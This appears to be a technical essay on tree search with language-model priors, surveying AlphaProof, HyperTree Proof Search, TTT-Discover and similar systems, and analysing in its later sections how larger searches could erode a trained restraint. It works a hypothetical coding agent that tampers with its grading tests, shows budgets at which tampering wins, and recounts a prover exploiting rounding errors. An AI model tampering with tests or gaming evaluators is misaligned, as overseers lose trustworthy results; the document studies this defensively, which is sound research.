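The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). If each of 30 tokens has a probability of 0.6, the product is about 0.0000002. A program that used this number directly as P(a) would have almost no exploration bonus and would follow its first value estimates. Rescaling the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1 restores the bonus but still favours short text. A continuation of 40 such tokens gets only 0.6 percent of the prior of a 30-token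 one.

Rescaling also counts the model's probabilities twice, because likely continuations enter the sample more often and then get a higher prior. Sampled MuZero, by Hubert and colleagues, corrects for this by multiplying each action's policy probability by its share of the samples, dividing by the probability with which the program sampled it, and rescaling the results. If the program samples directly from the policy, the two probabilities cancel and the prior is the action's share of the samples. Four different continuations, each sampled once, then get a prior of 0.25 each, even if the model assigns one of them a hundred times the probability of another.

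Take four candidates and 32 visits, with c = 1.25. Evaluators in this field usually give values from 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.1 now means ten percentage points of estimated success. The prior weight is 1.25 × sqrt(32) / (4 + 32), or 0.196. Suppose the evaluator prefers the candidate with the lowest prior, P2, and rates the other three equally. The balance condition then gives the smallest value gap that makes it the most visited:

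gap = prior weight × (1 + P1 − P2) × (P1 − P2) / P1

P1 is the highest prior. With only two candidates, the formula reduces to the two-move version used for board games. The language model's rescaled probabilities in the table are 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

| Treatment of the prior | P1 | P2 | Smallest gap at 32 visits | Crossover budget for a gap of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.30 | about 360 visits |
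| Flattened, temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.19 | about 140 visits |
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | any | none |

With rescaled probabilities, the language model's prior determines the choice unless the evaluator's estimates differ by at least 30 percentage points. One level deeper in the search tree, the required gap is 38 points for a position with 16 visits and 45 points for one with 8. With equal priors, the evaluator's estimates determine the ranking from the start, and the language model influences the search only through the candidates it generates.

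### What the evaluator can measure

The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) finds that tree-search methods for language models differ mainly in their evaluators. Some score each intermediate step, and others score only the finished answer. *SCPRM* (2026) scores each step. It answers questions by following links in a database of facts, using a learned scorer to guide a UCT-like search that has no prior.

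The kind of evaluator also determines the size of the value gaps. If one program passes a test suite and another fails, the gap is 1, which settles the choice much as the result of a finished game does. Learned scorers often give all candidates similar scores. With the rescaled priors above, scores of 0.68 and 0.69 would put the crossover at about 37,000 visits, far beyond any language-model budget.

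In *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search*, Fang and Wang (2026) deal with this by rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, as MuZero does with its search values, and then applying an exponential curve that spreads out the highest ones. If the scores so far run from 0.60 to 0.70, rescaling widens the gap from 0.01 to 0.10. The curve then widens it to 0.17, at the steepness they used for one coding test. In our example, this would lower the crossover from 37,000 visits to about 115. Changing the scoring can therefore matter more than any realistic increase in budget.

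Visit counts can also overstate how much information a search has gathered. When a program runs several descents at once, they may all reach the same text, and a deterministic scorer gives that text the same score each time. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* therefore merges the duplicates before updating the tree. Its tests include a language model playing Sokoban.

### HyperTree Proof Search

Formal theorem proving suits tree search because a computer can check every step. The prover applies a tactic, a command that either solves the current goal or replaces it with new subgoals. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model to propose tactics and a second output of the same model, the critic, to estimate the chance that a goal is provable.

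A tactic that creates several subgoals is useful only if the prover can solve all of them. Each simulation therefore descends into every subgoal, and the tactic's value is the product of the subgoals' values. If two subgoals each have a 60 percent chance of being solved, the tactic's value is 0.36. Untried tactics get a first-play value of 0.5, so a tactic that splits the goal can look worse than one the search hasn't tried.

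Lample and colleagues compared PUCT with a rule that follows the distribution maximising the KL-regularised objective of Grill and colleagues, with the same prior weight. PUCT did better in Metamath and Lean, two established proof languages. The KL-regularised rule did better in Equations, a simpler environment the team built for proving mathematical identities. They give no figures for this comparison, so it shows only that neither rule was better in all three environments.

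The program also varied the balance between prior and value. For every proof attempt, it drew a new exploration constant c between 0.01 and 100, along with the number of tactics per goal (8 to 48) and the sampling temperature. Crossover budgets depend on the square of c, so they varied by a factor of up to 100 million between attempts. At a goal with 1,000 visits and 32 tactics, the prior weight could be anywhere from 0.0003 to 3.1. At 3.1, the critic's value estimates can hardly ever outweigh a clear preference in the prior. In Equations, systems trained with these random settings proved 78.1 percent of the identities, compared with 73.8 percent for fixed settings. In Metamath, the results were mixed.

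The team also removed the critic by giving every unsolved goal a value of 0.5.

| Critic | Metamath, validation | Metamath, test | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on search values | 68.6% | 57.4% | 78.1% |
| None | 64.8% | 52.2% | 65.6% |
| Trained to give every unproved goal 0 | 67.6% | 57.4% | 63.1% |

Without a critic, only the policy and the proof checker's results guided the search, and the system still proved most of what the full version proved. In Equations, the system did worse with a badly trained critic than with none. Each version was trained separately, so the table doesn't isolate the critic's effect on a single search.

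### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for Lean. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It uses PUCT with AlphaZero's growing exploration constant and adjusts the prior with a temperature.

AlphaProof's value network predicts how many steps remain in the proof. The program converts this into a search value by raising a discount factor to the power of the remaining steps minus one. A one-step difference therefore changes the search value less when more steps remain. With a discount of 0.9, for example, the gap between 5 and 6 remaining steps is 0.066, but between 30 and 31 it is 0.0047. The second gap requires a crossover budget almost 200 times as large, so the policy controls the search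 for much longer at the start of a long proof than near its end.

When a tactic has split the goal into subgoals, the search uses a different rule. It gives every subgoal the same prior, so the policy network does not affect the choice, and it prefers the subgoal with the lowest value because a proof fails if its hardest part fails.

AlphaProof also samples more tactics at a position as its visit count N grows, which gives unsampled tactics something like a first-visit budget. It runs a new sampling round whenever the number of earlier rounds is at most C × N^α, where C and α are constants. With C = 1, α = 0.5 and four tactics per round, a position would have received 24 samples by its 32nd visit. The chance of missing a tactic with a probability of 5 percent would then be 29 percent, compared with 81 percent after the first round.

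The table shows the share of problems solved at different amounts of computation per problem. A TPU is Google's chip for machine learning.

| Computation per problem | Past Olympiad problems | Putnam competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Retraining on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Retraining on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

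Increasing the search budget 360-fold added 10 to 12 percentage points. We can't attribute the whole gain to value estimates overriding the prior, because a larger budget also produces new candidates and allows more independent attempts. In the last two rows, the program generated many variants of the problem and trained both outputs of the network on them. This helped with problems that search alone hadn't solved, which suggests that better proposals or better values were more useful there than additional visits.

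### Searches with a rank-based prior or none

Several systems from 2026 keep the form of PUCT's bonus but drop the policy prior. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, which looks for a single record-breaking solution to a problem, such as the fastest program for a given calculation. It stores earlier solutions and uses PUCT to choose which of them the language model should try to improve next. A solution's prior depends on its rank by measured performance. Its search value is the best result obtained from it so far, whereas AlphaZero uses the average.

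Both terms of the score therefore come from measured results, and the choice doesn't depend on the language model's probabilities. When AlphaZero searches a board game, an untried move's bonus grows as the search tries other moves. TTT-Discover adds up to two solutions to the store each time it expands one, which spreads the priors over more candidates. If the search hasn't yet expanded the top-ranked solution, that solution's bonus is about 32 percent of the range of scores in the store after 10 expansions. After 400 expansions, the corresponding bonus is only about 5 percent, so the search may never expand a poor solution.

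The program also trains the language model on its own attempts during the search. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured the effect of each part on a programming task where the best human solution ran in 1,371 microseconds.

| Training during the search | Starting point for new attempts | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Chosen by PUCT | 1,203 |
| Yes | Usually the best solution so far | 1,329 |
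| Yes | Always from scratch | 5,274 |
| No | Chosen by PUCT | 2,061 |
| No | Always from scratch | 5,352 |

Reusing earlier solutions made the largest difference, and training helped only when combined with reuse. PUCT beat the simple rule of mostly taking the best solution by 10 percent on one task, so the exact form of the bonus may matter little here.

Fang and Wang's method, ExTS, is for searches of tens to hundreds of model calls. It uses the bonus c sqrt(N) / (1 + n(a)) with c = 1 and no prior, because they consider a prior too specific to each task. With four candidates, leaving out P(a) has the same effect as equal priors and c = 4, which gives a prior weight of 0.63 at 32 visits. A candidate whose value estimate is 0.17 above the other three then gets only 31 percent of the visits, compared with 25 percent with no lead. ExTS counters this spreading by stretching the scores and by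 allowing extra branches only at positions that score well enough.

With one fixed configuration, ExTS reached 64.9 percent accuracy on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, compared with 58.6 percent for the previous method. It solved 19.1 percent of hard programming problems, compared with 18.1 percent for ordinary tree search, a difference of fewer than two problems. It made no real difference on another test, HoVeR. These comparisons test the whole method, so they can't isolate the effect of dropping the prior.

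A language model can also change its proposals as the search goes on, which AlphaZero's policy network cannot do for a position it has already evaluated. Tabei (2026), in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets*, searches for changes that would get a rejected application, such as one for credit, approved. The search has 30 model calls, each of which returns several proposals. The prompt lists recent proposals and whether the decision system accepted them, so these verdicts influence the next proposals directly, without going through visit counts.

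*Branch2Skill* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as both policy and evaluator. The model proposes three next steps at a time and then rates each partial solution, for 40 iterations per problem. If the candidates' probabilities are unavailable, they get equal priors. Asking whether the policy or the evaluator controls the search then means comparing two prompts to one network, and a misconception can affect both. A second model condenses the finished trees into written instructions, which the first model later follows without search. Search results therefore become part of the policy, as in AlphaZero's training, but in the form of text. With these instructions, GPT-5.5 scored 60.5 percent on a test of research-level mathematics, up from 37.6 percent.

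### Tree search in general-purpose models

DeepSeek's work on its reasoning model R1 shows why these designs vary so much. In January 2025 the company reported that it had tried tree search while developing R1, but the model did not keep improving that way. The space of possible texts was far larger than in chess, limiting the extensions per position led the search into local optima, and a reliable value model for partial answers was hard to train. R1 instead learned from the results of whole answers. AlphaProof avoided much of the difficulty because Lean checks its work.

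R1 writes its reasoning as one long text, which has no visit counts, so the crossover formula doesn't apply to it. The developers of the current leading commercial models haven't published enough detail for outsiders to tell whether a tree search contributes to the answers. Most searches that outsiders can examine are ones that researchers build around such a model, as Ren and colleagues did with GPT-5.5 and Fang and Wang did with several Claude models. Outsiders know the outer program's settings in these searches, even if they don't know how the model works internally.

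### Can more search weaken a trained restraint?

Suppose a coding agent has learned not to tamper with the tests that grade its work. If the restraint consists only of the policy giving tampering a low probability, and the evaluator scores only test results, the prior weight measures how strongly the restraint still affects the agent's choices. That weight falls as the search grows, so more search seems to make the agent less restrained.

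The inference needs five premises:

- The restraint is in the policy and nowhere else.
- The evaluator scores only success at the task.
- The forbidden action scores higher than the permitted ones.
- The search has the forbidden action among its candidates.
- The program plays the most visited or highest-valued candidate without a further check.

In a hypothetical example, three honest candidates have priors of 0.54, 0.33 and 0.11 and a value of 0.50 each, while tampering has a prior of 0.02 and a value of 0.95. With c = 1.25 and a first-play value of 0.50, the search first tries tampering on the 49th simulation, and tampering is the most visited candidate from the 76th onward. An agent that chooses the most visited candidate would therefore behave well in tests with 32 or 64 simulations but tamper when given 128.

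If the program instead sets each prior to the candidate's share of the samples, all four candidates get 0.25, and tampering leads from the fifth simulation. The low probability the policy gives tampering then affects the search only by making tampering less likely to be sampled as a candidate.

### The limit set by sampling

The sampling step limits how far search can weaken the restraint. If the policy tampers once in 50 attempts, a set of four samples includes tampering 7.8 percent of the time. The search can therefore raise the tampering rate for that decision from 2 percent to at most 7.8 percent, however many simulations it runs on those four candidates, though drawing more samples would raise that limit.

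| Samples | Policy does it once in 50 | Once in 1,000 | Once in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.8% | 0.4% | 0.0004% |
| 32 | 48% | 3.2% | 0.003% |
| 25,600 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 2.5% |

The last row matches the number of attempts in a full TTT-Discover run, although the table assumes a fixed policy and TTT-Discover trains its policy during the run. TTT-Discover returns the best solution found anywhere in the run. In this kind of search, a restraint that fails once in 1,000 attempts offers almost no protection if the failure scores highest. A program like AlphaProof that keeps adding samples falls between the extremes, because its limit on samples rises with visits.

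The number of candidates sampled often matters more than the number of simulations. Raising the budget from 32 to 3,200 simulations while keeping four candidates is much less risky than raising both numbers.

### The policy's hold on later steps

Many forbidden plans take several steps. For example, an agent may have to find the test files, edit them and hide the change, and a restrained policy assigns each step a low probability. The later steps lie near the edge of the tree, where the prior still determines which actions are searched. If the search never reaches the edited tests, the value estimate for opening their folder does not rise.

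This protection fails if the evaluator can predict the benefit from the first step alone. For example, an evaluator that has learned that access to the test files usually leads to a high mark will rate the first step highly without evaluating the later ones. The protection also weakens as the budget grows, because the search reaches further ahead.

### Training that uses the search's results

A finished system rarely has its restraint only in the policy and its pursuit of reward only in the value estimate. AlphaProof trains its policy only on steps from successful proofs and disproofs. If an agent were trained this way on a flawed test, every successful act of tampering would become an example to imitate, and the policy would lose its restraint even at a constant search budget.

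HyperTree Proof Search produced something close to this by accident. An early version of Equations checked numerical expressions with rounded arithmetic. The prover "proved" 2 = 3 by applying the exponential function to both sides until the computer rounded both to zero. By exploiting such errors, the system reached 100 percent accuracy and could prove any statement. Lample and colleagues stopped it by requiring exact arithmetic. The policy had no trained restraint to lose, so the case shows only how thoroughly search and training together can exploit an evaluator.

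Joint training can also protect the restraint, because a value network trained on a restrained policy's play may give a low value to positions where only a forbidden action would succeed. TTT-Discover adds a penalty for moving away from the original language model, which should slow the loss of any restraint that model had. Yuksekgonul and colleagues don't report testing this effect.

### Putting restraint into the evaluator

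If the evaluator subtracts 0.50 from the score for tampering, the value of tampering in the example falls from 0.95 to 0.45, below that of the honest candidates. More search then strengthens the restraint, because the evaluator and the policy both rate tampering low. This penalty is the most direct answer to the inference, but it depends on the evaluator recognising tampering. If the evaluator has an independent 10 percent chance of missing each of ten variants, there is a 65 percent chance that it misses at least one. A search that compares all ten will tend to pick a missed variant, for the same reason that it picks overestimated moves.

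Fang and Wang encountered a harmless version of this problem when a model had to identify molecules from laboratory spectra. The scorer measured similarity to the right answer, so it also gave high scores to wrong molecules with nearly the same structure.

A filter that removes forbidden candidates before the search starts doesn't weaken as the search grows, because no budget can bring them back. AlphaProof discards invalid tactics this way and separately checks every finished proof, including which axioms it relies on. A larger search will still find more of whatever the filter lets through.

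### AlphaGo Zero as a model for alignment

Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, took a more hopeful view of search. In Christiano's proposal, a system repeatedly uses its current policy to reach better decisions than the policy would make alone, then trains the policy to make those decisions directly. AlphaGo Zero does this with tree search. He suggested that researchers could test safer ways of improving the policy within the same architecture, and that this might solve much of the alignment problem if powerful AI systems turned out to resemble AlphaGo Zero.

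The proposal works only if the improvement step preserves what the policy was trained to care about. A commenter on the post doubts that tree search would preserve a simple goal in the real world. The commenter also considers the training step unsafe as it stands and thinks making it safe is the hardest part of the plan. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, sees a weakness in the comparison itself, because people measure a Go program only by winning and so don't separate what it can do from what it is trying to do. In terms of the five premises, Go has no forbidden move that wins, so tree search in Go can't show whether a restraint would survive.

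A broader objection from alignment research applies to any agent that looks for the plan its evaluator rates highest. Such an agent pursues high ratings rather than the outcome they stand for, and a strong enough search will find plans where the two differ. On this view, designing an agent that way is a mistake, however good the evaluator. Defenders reply that for some tasks there is no behaviour to imitate and no easy way to practise, so the agent has to plan with a model of the world and some learned measure of success. Others worry that if the agent's own goals don't support the restraint, safety depends on an outside safeguard that must never fail.

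PUCT with a language model chooses from only the few plans that the policy generates, and the prior can still keep it from choosing the highest-rated one. The objection becomes stronger as the number of samples grows, and it applies almost fully to a search that returns the best of 25,600 attempts.

### A direct test

The evidence on trained restraints is indirect, but a direct experiment would be simple. It would use a policy with a known restraint and tasks where breaking the restraint raises the score, such as programming problems with editable tests. The experimenter would keep both networks fixed, vary the number of samples per position and the number of simulations separately, and count forbidden actions. If sampling sets the limit, the rate of forbidden actions for a single decision should rise from 2 percent without search to at most 7.8 percent with 4 samples and 28 percent with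 16, then stay level as simulations increase. If the rate keeps rising with simulations alone, the prior was still suppressing the action after sampling. If it doesn't rise at all, probably either the evaluator also gives forbidden actions low values or the search isn't reaching the steps where they raise the score.
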